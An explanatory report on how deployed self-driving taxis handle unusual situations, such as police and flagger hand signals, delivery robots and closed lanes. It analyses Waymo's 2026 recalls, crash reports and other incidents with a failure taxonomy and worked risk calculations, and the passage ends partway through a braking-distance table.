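# How deployed self-driving cars handle unusual situations: hand signals, delivery robots and closed roads

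## How a driverless car decides, and where an unusual situation can defeat it

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS) that can drive it without a human driver. The ADS consists of the sensors, computers and software that observe the road, choose a path and control the steering, brakes and motor. Companies in the United States, China and the Gulf now run these cars as taxis, called robotaxis, with nobody at the wheel. The cars mostly meet ordinary traffic. The difficult situations are what engineers call edge cases, such as a worwho waves cars past a stop sign, a delivery robot that turns back into the road, or a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. A more exact term is "unmodelled situation", which is one that the system's categories, predictions or rules do not cover, or cover wrongly.

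### From sensor to steering

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a flagger, a road worker who directs traffic with a stop/slow paddle, stands in the middle of a city street 60 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h. The car would reach her in a little over five seconds, during which the whole chain has to run many times.

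Cameras record the colour and outline of a person near the car. Lidar measures her distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar measures her speed from the change in frequency of its echo. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. Detection software then picks out a compact upright shape from this data and draws a three-dimensional box around it. Classification software assigns the shape a category and a probability, such as "pedestrian, 97%". Developers choose the categories beforehand, so the software has to classify a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume as a pedestrian, as one of the other categories, or as an unknown object.

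Tracking links the flagger's box at one instant to her box at the next, which gives her a continuous identity, a position and a velocity. If a van passes between her and the car, the tracker has to keep her on record while no sensor can detect her. The time limit for this has to be long enough that the tracker doesn't drop people who are still there, but short enough that the car doesn't brake for people who have left.

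The prediction module estimates where she will go, typically as several possible futures with a probability for each: 90% that she stays put, 7% that she steps left, and so on. The planner generates candidate paths for the car and scores them. In simplified form, the score is

cost of a path = Σ (probability of a future × harm on that path in that future) + penalties for breaking rules + cost of delay

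where the sum runs over the predicted futures. The path with the lowest cost wins, and the control module turns it into steering and braking.

A driverless car can lose a flagger's instruction when one module passes information to the next. If the record of the flagger contains only a box, a label and a velocity, the planner receives "pedestrian, stationary" whether she is stopping traffic or waving it on. The car can then stay stopped when she waves it forward, even though every module has worked as designed. Tandon and colleagues argue that the standard pipeline has no explicit place for human instructions and that training data contains too few rare scenes. However, their evidence comes from published research and public incident records, and an operator's private software may well include a field for gestures.

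Maps can also cause errors. Robotaxis rely on detailed maps that their operators prepare in advance. When the roadway suddenly changes, the map conflicts with what the sensors detect, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains. The software then has to use displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals to decide whether to follow the map or the sensors.

Developers who train a system end to end replace much of this chain with one large neural network that takes in sensor data, outputs a path, and learns mostly by imitating recorded human driving. There is no hand-designed record in the middle, and so no fixed point where the flagger's gesture is lost. The network could in principle learn to respond to a beckoning arm from drivers who did so. But it needs enough examples, and engineers have a harder time finding faults because there may be no intermediate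 label or prediction to inspect. Many real systems mix the two designs. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system practices by trial and error in simulation. The Chinese operator Pony AI argues in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that imitation builds basic skill, but only reinforcement learning can take a system past the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangers. The company makes this argument to its investors and provides no test of rare scenes to support it.

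### Level 4 and its limits

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2 a human supervises all the time, and at Level 3 a human must take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which do all the driving and respond to problems without needing a human to take over, but only within set limits. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

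The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an operator lets its system drive. An operator can change these limits overnight, but the car still has to stay within them. On 6 November 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, changed its domain so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, Infobae reports, three Waymo cars drove through stretches of freeway that cones marked as closed. This kind of limit works only if the operator knows about the closure or the car detects it.

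When a Level 4 system cannot safely continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The car may slow down, pull over and switch on its hazard lights. It may also request remote assistance, in which a distant human gives advice while the car keeps control of its own driving. Tandon and colleagues point out that this approach assumes that less motion means less risk and that everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary car. In bad weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as intended and partly blocked traffic, in one place on a ramp.

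This fallback has a second weakness, which matters more in situations the software doesn't model. The software triggers the fallback when its measures of confidence in detection, forecasting or planning drop. If it makes an error while those measures stay high, the car keeps driving. The same gap in the software can therefore make a car stop where any human would proceed, or continue where any human would stop.

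### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Older safety standards for cars mainly cover faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works but the system's design is not good enough for the circumstances. It sorts driving situations by whether the developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

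| | Developers know of it | Developers do not know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A pedestrian waits at a crossing, and the car yields | A loose sofa slides into the lane, and the car brakes for it as an unknown object |
| Unsafe | Low sun hides a traffic light, and engineers are working on a fix | A flagger holds her paddle upside down, and the car takes "slow" for "stop" or the reverse |

(The examples are invented.) Developers try to find unknown unsafe situations through test driving and simulation, and then to make the known ones safe by changing the software or narrowing the domain. They can never show that no unknown unsafe situations remain, but they can offer evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

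An unmodelled situation, meaning one that the software doesn't cover or covers wrongly, often starts in that box. The sofa is unmodelled and harmless. A situation can also remain unmodelled after engineers know about it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs or between the cones of active work zones. In November it recalled about 4,500 because 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, although the company already knew by then that its cars could encounter closed lanes.

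### Four kinds of failure

Failures in unusual situations fall into four kinds, depending on what goes wrong between sensing the scene and planning a path. The examples are again invented.

- Recognition failure: the system does not detect something or does not grasp what it is. A man carries a large mirror across the street. The car detects only the reflected road and keeps its speed.
- Memory failure: the system recognises something but stops acting on it once it is out of view. A child runs behind a parked van. A second later the car drops her from its record and speeds up.
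- Prediction failure: the system recognises something but expects it to move or act in the wrong way. A street sweeper passes the car's lane and stops. The car moves off behind it, and the sweeper reverses.
- Priority failure: the system detects the situation but lets the wrong rule or goal win. A firefighter holds up a hand at a junction. The car registers the gesture, but the light is green and it goes.

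A recognition or memory failure leaves the hazard out of the planner's score, and a prediction failure gives it the wrong probabilities. A priority failure gives it the wrong weights, though the probabilities may be right. The remedy depends on the type of failure, so more training pictures of firefighters will not help a car that has already registered the raised hand.

One incident can involve several kinds of failure. A car might label a flagger as a pedestrian and miss her paddle, lose sight of her behind a truck, and then follow its mapped lane into the roadworks. Tandon and colleagues sort incidents by module (perception, planning or control) and assign seven of their eleven to two modules. Even a single label can be hard to justify from outside the car. They classify driving through emergency scenes and into downed wires as perception failures, which is plausible for something as thin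 as a wire. But a car that detected the emergency scene and prioritized staying in its lane over keeping out would have looked the same to a bystander.

### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 15 US markets in early October and provided over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data to give 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Waymo's cars have kept off freeways since November because California barred them and the company suspended freeway service in other states, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports. Tesla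 had 1,556 robotaxis registered in Texas on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) gives 1,321 for Waymo in the same state a week earlier, but a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla announced its first million miles without human supervision in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, but Waymo had reached 270 million by October. Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel for anyone at the scene to use, has carried over a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, reports that a federal exemption in July let Zoox charge for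 rides, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year.

The Chinese company Baidu operates or tests its Apollo Go cars in 30 cities in China and abroad. Baidu (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that the cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, including driving with a safety operator on board. In a July release, Baidu (2026) said that about two thirds of the kilometres up to May were fully driverless, and that the cars provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year.

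### Where the evidence comes from

Videos, news stories and testimony from passengers, bystanders and reporters show what a car did but rarely why, and they cover only what somebody happened to film or complain about. Five of the eleven incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected come from the news site CalMatters' account of a single hearing.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, first issued a Standing General Order (SGO) in 2021 under which operators must report crashes if an automated system was driving at the time or shortly before. An SGO report gives the place, the vehicle, any injuries and a short narrative, which the operator writes and can ask the agency to keep confidential. Only a crash triggers a report, so a car that weaves between traffic cones without hitting anything may never appear in these records.

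Such cases can appear in a Part 573 report, which federal regulations require a manufacturer to file within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. The report gives the manufacturer's account of the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. It is often the closest thing to a public explanation of what went wrong. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, so a recall need not take cars off the street.

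In experiments, researchers can show a system the same gesture a hundred times and change one detail at a time. But most of them have to use the models they can get, which rarely include commercial driving software. Operators describe that software in blog posts, technical papers and letters to officials, but outsiders can check little of what they say. Operators, insurers, journalists and academics also compile fleet statistics from miles and crashes, which help put single incidents in proportion. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, for example, but the Los Angeles Times found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. For any one rare situation, such as a flagger with a paddle, the crash counts are too small to learn much from.

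## Incident reports: workers and police who direct traffic by hand

In manual traffic control, a person directs traffic by hand, and drivers on American roads must follow that person's instructions even when they conflict with signs and signals. A driver has to notice the person, judge whether they have the authority to direct traffic, work out whether they are addressing the driver's lane, and keep following their instruction until they change it. Driverless cars have failed at several of these steps. In the best-documented crash, on 8 May 2026, a Waymo failed at the last step when it stopped for a police officer but did not stay stopped.

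### The signals a driver has to know

The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the federal standard for American road signs and markings, defines three signals for flaggers. Their main tool is a paddle, an octagonal sign at least 18 inches (46 cm) wide on a handle. One face reads STOP in white on red, and the other reads SLOW in black on orange.

| Signal | Paddle, on an outstretched arm | Free hand |
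|---|---|---|
| Stop | STOP face towards the traffic | Above the shoulder, palm towards the traffic |
| Proceed | SLOW face towards the traffic | Waves the traffic on |
| Slow down | SLOW face towards the traffic | Optional: moves up and down, palm down |

A flagger's paddle has STOP on one face and SLOW on the other, so she releases a queue by turning it from STOP to SLOW and waving. In an emergency she may use a red flag instead. She holds it out across the lane to stop traffic and has to lower it out of drivers' sight before she waves them on. With either tool, a flagger who follows the manual never shows drivers a stop signal while waving them on.

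Police officers have more freedom because the United States has no single national set of police gestures. Academies commonly teach officers to stop a driver by pointing at him, waiting for eye contact and then raising a palm, and to start him by pointing and then sweeping the hand past the face. Some officers also use a whistle, with one long blast for stop and two short ones for go. Many European countries follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which a raised arm stops everyone who can still stop safely, and an outstretched arm stops anyone whose path would cross the line of the arm. Chinese traffic police have had eight standard gestures since 2007.

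The authority to direct traffic comes from state law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that many states have copied in part, requires drivers to obey police officers, firefighters, work-zone flaggers and uniformed adult crossing guards who have legal power to direct traffic. States differ on whether a flagger, as opposed to a police officer, may wave cars through a red light. A car's software has to judge from appearance who has this authority. High-visibility clothing helps, since the federal manual requires flaggers to wear it, but anyone can buy a vest. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises the case of someone other than a police officer waving a car through a red light. The software should usually ignore that person, but at a junction with a power cut and no police, a sensible human driver might well follow a volunteer's signals.

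A self-driving car also has to work out whom a gesture is meant for. An officer in the middle of a four-way junction may hold up a palm to one road while beckoning to another, so a label such as "officer, waving" is useless to a planner unless it also records which lane the officer is waving at. Human drivers can tell from the officer's shoulders and gaze and from which cars start to move. They also cope with improvised signals, such as a nod, a jabbed finger, or an arm that circles impatiently because the driver missed the first wave. Hogan takes this as a sign that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following, and he groups hand direction with the traffic break, in which police cars weave across a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them.

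### From a demonstration in Tempe to complaints from the police

Waymo has worked on gestures since 2016, starting with cyclists' arm signals, according to Glon in *Waymo's self-driving prototype obeys a traffic cop's hand signals*. In early 2019 it published a video from Tempe, Arizona, of a Chrysler Pacifica test vehicle at an intersection where the traffic lights had gone out. The car stopped at the right place, marked the officer in the intersection with a yellow rectangle, waited while he held it back and drove on when he waved.

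The video shows that the software could tell "stop" from "go" on at least one occasion seven years ago. Waymo chose the clip and sped it up, so viewers can't tell whether there were failed attempts. The problem was also easier because the traffic lights were out, so no signal conflicted with the officer's instructions. Glon writes that the car treated the officer as the authority because it had already detected a missing light. The video doesn't show whether the system would give an officer priority over a working light, for example by stopping at a green light when the officer raised a palm.

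The German inspection company TÜV SÜD later reviewed Waymo's programme for dealing with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. TÜV SÜD found that the programme met industry standards, including for the cars' response to traffic officers' hand signals, Futurism reports. This kind of verdict is pass or fail. It shows that the cars can respond to hand signals and that an outside company has checked this, but it doesn't measure how often they misread an officer.

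Police officers who encountered the cars every day were less satisfied. The fullest collection of their views is *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research and membership body for American police leaders. PERF spoke to officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. A common complaint was that the cars do not always respond properly when officers direct traffic, mostly when something like a funeral procession or a big event has changed the usual flow.

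Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in San Francisco, said that the cars have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control". She described a Waymo that stopped for one of the motorcycle officers holding an intersection for a motorcade, then drove around his motorcycle and into the motorcade's lane. The software probably did not lose track of the officer, since he was presumably in plain view throughout. Robotaxis routinely steer around stationary vehicles that block a lane, such as delivery vans, and the planner may have treated the motorcycle as one of these. That would be a recognition failure if the software did not identify the officer as directing traffic, or a priority failure if it did but drove around him anyway.

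Lieutenant William White in Austin complained that cars from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned and has since closed, kept approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety. He also listed inconsistent responses to traffic control, especially with mounted officers, among the main problems with Waymo.

These are a few officials' recollections, without counts, and police hear mainly about the encounters that go badly. But the same officials told PERF that they had not found the cars any more dangerous to the public than human drivers, so they are hard to dismiss as opponents of the technology. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, also identified a "pattern" of such interference and demanded a solution from the companies.

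### A stop sign and a beckoning arm

A video from January 2025 shows a Waymo waiting to turn left at a construction site. A worker waves it on with one arm while holding a stop sign in his other hand, its red face toward the car. The Waymo jerks to a halt and does not turn.

Under the federal manual these two signals contradict each other, because the STOP face means stay and the wave belongs with the SLOW face. Futurism suggests that the mixed signals confused the software but would not have troubled a human driver. A Reddit user it quotes sided with the car, arguing that a stop sign means stop. Both have a point. A human driver would see the worker looking at her and waving, and would conclude that he had probably forgotten to turn the sign. He may not even have a correct way to hold it, because a paddle has two faces, and at a junction with three or four approaches a worker who shows SLOW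 to one road can easily be showing STOP to another.

The video can't settle which part of the system balked. If the software read the sign and missed the arm, this was a recognition failure. If it registered both and let the sign win, it was a priority failure, although one that a strict reading of the manual supports. A third possibility is that the planner understood the wave quite well and still found the turn too risky. Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the system puts the chance that the worker wants it to go at 90%. If it waits and he did want it to go, the delay costs 1 unit. If it goes and he did not, the possible collision costs 100 units. Then

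expected cost of waiting = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
expected cost of going = 0.1 × 100 = 10

and the car stays where it is. With these costs it would have to be about 99% sure before it moved. An experienced driver gets round this by creeping forward at walking pace, ready to brake, and watching the worker's reaction. If creeping cuts the cost of a mistake to 5 units, its expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which beats waiting, and it becomes the better choice at anything above about 83%. So a car can recognise a gesture and still freeze in front of it, if its planner has no cheap way to test a guess. A planner whose estimate hovers around such a threshold might also start and stop by turns, which would look much like the juddering in the video.

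Nobody was hurt, and the cost of the error was a blocked lane. The crash sixteen months later went the other way.

### The crash of 8 May 2026

Waymo described this crash to NHTSA in the filing for recall 26E087. *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, TecnoAndroid's Italian account of the filing, reports that a Waymo approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped completely at the stop line. Cross traffic then passed between the car and the officer and hid him from its sensors. The intersection now looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

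Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo submitted in May under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO). Waymo had probably reported the same crash before. A Waymo Jaguar I-Pace with nobody at the wheel was heading west in the rightmost lane in Austin, towards an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, then drove into the intersection once the cross traffic had cleared. A southbound car, directed by one of the officers, entered from the Waymo's right. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the front left of the other car struck its front right side.

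| | Recall filing, as TecnoAndroid retells it | Crash report, as Platform Aeronaut reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| When and where | 8 May 2026, no city | May 2026, day withheld, 10:01 a.m., Austin |
| Why the Waymo stopped | An officer signalled it to stop | No reason |
| View of the officer | Cross traffic hid him | No mention |
| Why it moved off | The intersection looked clear | The cross traffic had cleared |
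| The other vehicle | Came from behind a large obstruction | Entered on an officer's direction |
| Consequences | A collision | 8 mph (13 km/h), no reported injuries, both cars towed |

The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since they match on the month, the police officers, the stop, the passing cross traffic and the second vehicle. But one omits the city and the other omits the day, so this is unconfirmed. The natural place to check is the chronology in Waymo's Part 573 report on the defect.

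If the two accounts describe the same crash, each omits an important fact. The SGO report makes the Waymo seem careful: it stopped, waited for a gap, and tried to yield when another vehicle came through. The report doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stay put, and it would equally fit a car that had never noticed the officers and was only giving way to cross traffic. The retelling of the recall filing includes the officer's signal, but makes the other vehicle sound like a surprise from behind an obstacle, when its driver was following an officer's instructions. Together, the accounts describe a Waymo that moved when police had told it to wait and collided with a vehicle whose driver was following police directions. The omissions in the SGO report may not have been deliberate, since it was a five-day report that Waymo reserved the right to correct later.

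TecnoAndroid's own explanation is that the system lost sight of the officer and kept no memory of his gesture. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* interprets the filing in the same way. That would be a memory failure, which fits best with what Waymo told the regulator but is still an inference. The software might instead have kept a record of the officer but had a rule that cleared his instruction as soon as the junction emptied, in which case the fault would lie in its priorities. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which happened without the car's logs.

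Waymo began to send out new software in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The public learned of the problem only after the repair. This timetable does not necessarily break the five-day rule for defect reports, because a crash alone does not start the five-day period. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

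The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be Waymo's whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It includes cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The car in Austin had the fifth, so Waymo evidently thought both generations had the fault. The company says it wants its cars to respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections. That aim leaves open whether the new software stores an instruction for longer, waits until it detects the officer again or requests advice from a remote human, and each of these would fail in different circumstances.

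### How long an instruction should last

Most trackers keep a record of people for a short time after an obstacle hides them, but that alone would not have prevented this crash. Such a tracker could have kept the officer's position and still lost his instruction. The system has to store the instruction separately, along with an estimate of whether it still applies.

Suppose that police holds last 30 seconds on average and end at random, so that a hold is as likely to end in the next second as in any other. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the car loses sight of the officer during a hold, the chance that the hold still applies t seconds later is

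P(t) = exp(−t/30)

which falls slowly at first:

| Seconds without a view | Chance that the hold still applies |
|---|---|
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 60 | 14% |

Suppose a worker or police officer has signaled two cars to stop, and a passing truck then blocks each car's view of that person for three seconds. The first car estimates a 90% chance that the signal still applies and waits, while the second discards the signal and treats the junction as an ordinary one. In a hundred such episodes, the second car would be wrong about 90 times. Most of these errors would have no consequences, since often no other car would be coming, so the fault could go unnoticed through many test miles.

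The empty junction should also have counted as only weak evidence that the hold had ended. Suppose the junction looks clear 90% of the time when a hold has just ended, but also 50% of the time while a hold continues, because an officer commonly clears one stream of traffic before releasing the next. The odds that the hold still applies start at about 9.5 to 1. Seeing a clear junction divides them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which leaves 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. When an officer is directing traffic, a gap usually means the officer is about to send other traffic through. According to the SGO report, this is roughly what happened in Austin.

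A car that remembers an officer's stop signal can wait too long after losing sight of the officer. With the numbers from the construction-site example, a car that relied only on elapsed time would start to creep after about 54 seconds without a view and would drive normally only after about 140. If the officer had released it after five seconds, the drivers behind would be honking long before it moved. The car should instead look for new evidence. The officer may come back into view, the next lane may start to move, or the car may be able to edge sideways to see better.

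The assumption that holds end at random may also be wrong, because officers tend to work in rough cycles. A hold that has lasted 40 seconds is probably nearer its end than one that has lasted five, and a good system would take that into account, though it makes little difference to a three-second gap. Legally, the officer decides when to release traffic, and a driver who has not seen the release signal should not guess.

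### Guns, tape and a drive-through

Police also need cars to stay out of places that have no stop line and nobody assigned to direct traffic. Officers there mostly improvise their gestures, and most of the evidence for these incidents comes from video.

In December 2025 a video from downtown Los Angeles showed a Waymo with a passenger inside turning through a street where police officers had their guns drawn on a man lying on the ground. Waymo responded in general terms, saying that it learns from unusual events like this one. Most human drivers would have understood the scene from the guns and the officers' posture, without waiting for a signal. The video cannot show whether the car had classified the officers as people directing it, as ordinary pedestrians or as part of a roadside stop that it could pass with some extra room. It seems likely that the car failed to recognise the situation,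 because few systems will have had much training on armed arrests, but the video would look the same if the car had recognised the situation and failed to give it priority.

In April 2026, a Waymo with someone inside entered a Whataburger drive-through lane in San Antonio from the wrong end. A TikTok video shows a police officer waving her arms at the car, apparently to get it unstuck. Police told a local news site that officers had followed the procedure for getting into the car and that someone had then moved it manually. Futurism could not establish whether that person was an officer or a remote employee, and its report includes no explanation from Waymo.

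The car may have ignored the police officer, or it may have detected her gestures but found no acceptable path, with a kerb on one side and customers' cars in front. An officer who waves both arms at a stuck vehicle could mean "back up", "come towards me" or "do something", and most human drivers would need her to shout an instruction. The clearer error came before she arrived, when the car chose the wrong end of the lane.

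On the evening of 20 November 2026, two weeks after Waymo finished its hand-signal update, police in Phoenix were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. According to one of two accounts of the incident, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, a Waymo drove through the tape around the scene and got stuck in the intersection. An officer walked up and called the company's support line, and Waymo's staff guided the car out remotely.

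Waymo gave the station a different account, saying the car was empty and had stopped while trying to turn right. While it was stopped, an officer tied tape from a traffic pole to the rear bumper of a patrol car. The tape came off the bumper and fell to the ground in front of the Waymo, which then inched forward. The officer stepped in front of it and signalled it to stop, and it did. After he spoke to support, the Waymo backed up and left by another road.

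If the station's version is right, the car failed to recognise the tape or drove through it regardless. Waymo's version reflects better on the car, which obeys the only clear hand signal. But in that version the car stopped treating the road as closed when the tape fell, much as the car in the May crash stopped holding when the officer disappeared behind traffic. A human driver who had watched a police officer tie the tape would know that the road was still closed after it fell. The software update covered manual control at intersections and may never have dealt with tape, so the incident is weak evidence against the fix. The car's obedience to an officer directly in front of it is equally weak evidence for the fix, because nothing blocked the car's view.

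### Other companies, and the encounters nobody films

Nearly all of these cases involve Waymo, but that is weak evidence that its cars are worse than others at reading gestures. By the companies' autumn figures, Waymo's cars had driven about 270 times as far without a human driver as Tesla's, so if both misread officers equally often per mile, Waymo would have had about 270 incidents for each one of Tesla's. Police in Austin made much the same complaints about Cruise, the other American company that ran a large driverless service in several cities.

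Few failures with hand signals are on the public record for Tesla, Zoox and Baidu, but this has little to do with how well their cars read the signals. Tesla had NHTSA withhold the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether an officer was directing traffic in any of them. Zoox has a smaller fleet in fewer places. Baidu's cars in China are not covered by the American reporting order. The eight standard gestures may make police there somewhat easier for the cars to understand, but the standard does not apply to construction workers.

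Incident reports cannot show how often the cars respond correctly to people directing traffic, which is what matters most to a city. If each of 4,000 robotaxis met one such person per week, the fleet would have about 208,000 encounters a year. The cars would fail 2,080 times a year if they responded correctly 99% of the time, and 208 times at 99.9%. Ten publicly known failures a year would be consistent with either rate, because nobody knows whether the public hears of one failure in 20 or one in 200. The reports also leave out successful encounters, such as when a taxi stops for a police officer and then sets off when he waves.

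Single reports are also hard to verify because the operator often holds the only full recording. Lieutenant White told PERF that Waymo had never shown his department any video. In some cases the company answered a complaint by saying that it had checked its footage and that the car had operated within its parameters. White then happened to find an officer's body-camera recording of the incident, and he judged that the car had broken the law.

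## Incident reports: delivery robots, towed trucks and other unfamiliar objects

Some objects on the road are harder for developers to anticipate than police officers and flaggers. They look like one kind of object and move like another, such as a delivery robot that crosses with pedestrians or a pickup truck towed backwards. Robotaxis have hit several such objects, mostly at low speed and without injuring anyone. In four of these cases, the company explained the fault to NHTSA in a recall filing, so the causes are better documented than those of most hand-signal failures.

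### A robotaxi meets a delivery robot

Serve Robotics operates small wheeled robots that carry restaurant orders along pavements. On the evening of 27 December 2024, one of them was crossing a street in West Hollywood, California, when an empty Waymo turned right and hit it. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the crash and quotes both companies. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) leaves out the day and the street names but almost certainly concerns the same crash, since the month, the right turn, the robot and the speed all match. The two accounts give roughly this sequence:

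1. The Waymo approached the junction from the west on a green light, with its right indicator on. The robot was already on the crosswalk.
2. The robot stopped, and the Waymo began to turn into the rightmost lane.
3. The robot, which had reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its line and then moved forward again towards the ramp.
4. The Waymo braked hard, and its front hit the robot at 4 mph (6 km/h).
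5. The two machines stayed locked together for about a minute and then went their separate ways.

Waymo's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the robot paused at the kerb, but the company told NHTSA that it stopped in the leftmost lane of the street. The robot may have stopped twice. The location matters because a robot stopped at the kerb seems to have finished crossing, while one in a traffic lane plainly has not. TechCrunch reported no damage, but Waymo told NHTSA that both machines were damaged.

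The person who posted the video said the robot had run a red light, but TechCrunch could not tell from the footage. Waymo told NHTSA that the robot faced a steady red hand, the American "don't walk" signal. No independent evidence has confirmed this, and Waymo has an interest in the claim. Even if Waymo is right, the robot may have entered the road legally and been too slow to finish crossing. The steady hand forbids pedestrians to start crossing, and Waymo described the signal while the robot was on the crosswalk but did not say what it showed when the robot set off.

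Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as its supervisors normally do at road crossings. The robot may have moved awkwardly at the kerb because the supervisor was trying to find the ramp through a camera.

### What a label changes

When TechCrunch asked whether the car had seen the robot, Waymo's spokesperson said the system had correctly observed an inanimate object. The spokesperson added that the car's behaviour depends on how it classifies things, and that it takes more care around children and pedestrians. "Inanimate object" is accurate, but the term also covers buses, gates and cardboard boxes, each of which a driver would treat differently.

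An object's class affects the car's plan in three ways. The software uses the class to predict how the object will move: a pedestrian may step off the kerb at any moment, while a fallen mattress will probably stay put. The planner uses it to set how heavily to weight the harm from a collision. The class also determines which traffic rules apply, such as the duty to yield to people at a crossing.

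Waymo's cars give pedestrians a lot of room. In another of Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* filings, from San Francisco in February 2026, a car turning right on a green light began to slow before the crosswalk for a pedestrian. In Denver that August, a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian who was only waiting at the kerb, according to the company. A driver then hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed it into the robotaxi. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both human drivers thought the Waymo had stopped for no reason, though police cited the one who had followed too closely. Needless stops are also risky, so developers can't simply make their cars treat every object as a pedestrian.

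A delivery robot fits neither of the two obvious categories:

| | Pedestrian | Debris | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses crosswalks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can start from rest | Yes | Only if wind or a vehicle moves it | Yes |
| Warning before it moves | Head, shoulders, feet | None | Little or none |
| Reverses | Rarely | No | Often, to line itself up |
| Direct harm if a car hits it | Severe | Usually minor | Usually minor |

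A delivery robot moves much like a pedestrian, but hitting one is closer in seriousness to hitting debris, and a planner has to account for both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting, 1,000 to hitting a person and 20 to hitting a delivery robot. The car should then wait for a person if the chance of a collision is above 0.1%, but for a robot only if the chance is above 5%. A lower penalty for the robot is reasonable, since few people would want a car to value a robot and its cargo as highly as a child.

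Suppose a robot paused on a crosswalk has a 20% chance of moving into the car's path. The expected loss from turning is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the car waits. If the software predicts that the robot will behave like debris and puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.2 and the car turns. With these figures, the low value placed on the robot would not have caused the crash without the bad prediction. If the true chance were 3%, however, the car would turn even with perfect predictions, and it would occasionally hit a robot because of the value its designers chose.

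### Whether the Waymo had time to stop

Waymo's spokesperson said the robot drove into the turning lane just as the car entered the intersection, and that the car braked hard before making contact. If so, classifying the robot more accurately might not have prevented the collision.

The speed at impact shows how close the car came to stopping. A car that brakes steadily needs a distance of v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car still moving at 4 mph (1.79 m/s) needs

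1.79² / (2 × 7) ≈ 0.23 m

to stop. If the Waymo had been turning at 10 mph (4.47 m/s), it would have covered about that distance in 0.05 seconds. Braking a twentieth of a second earlier would have been enough, which is half the time that a lidar running at ten scans a second takes for one scan.

Its approach speed mattered just as much. Assume that the software needed 0.3 seconds to detect the robot's new movement and apply the brakes. A car that started at 10 mph and hit the robot at 4 mph would then have been 2.54 metres away when the robot set off. With the same distance and the same reaction time, other speeds give these results:

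| Speed in the turn | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 3.66 m | Hits the robot at about 9 mph |
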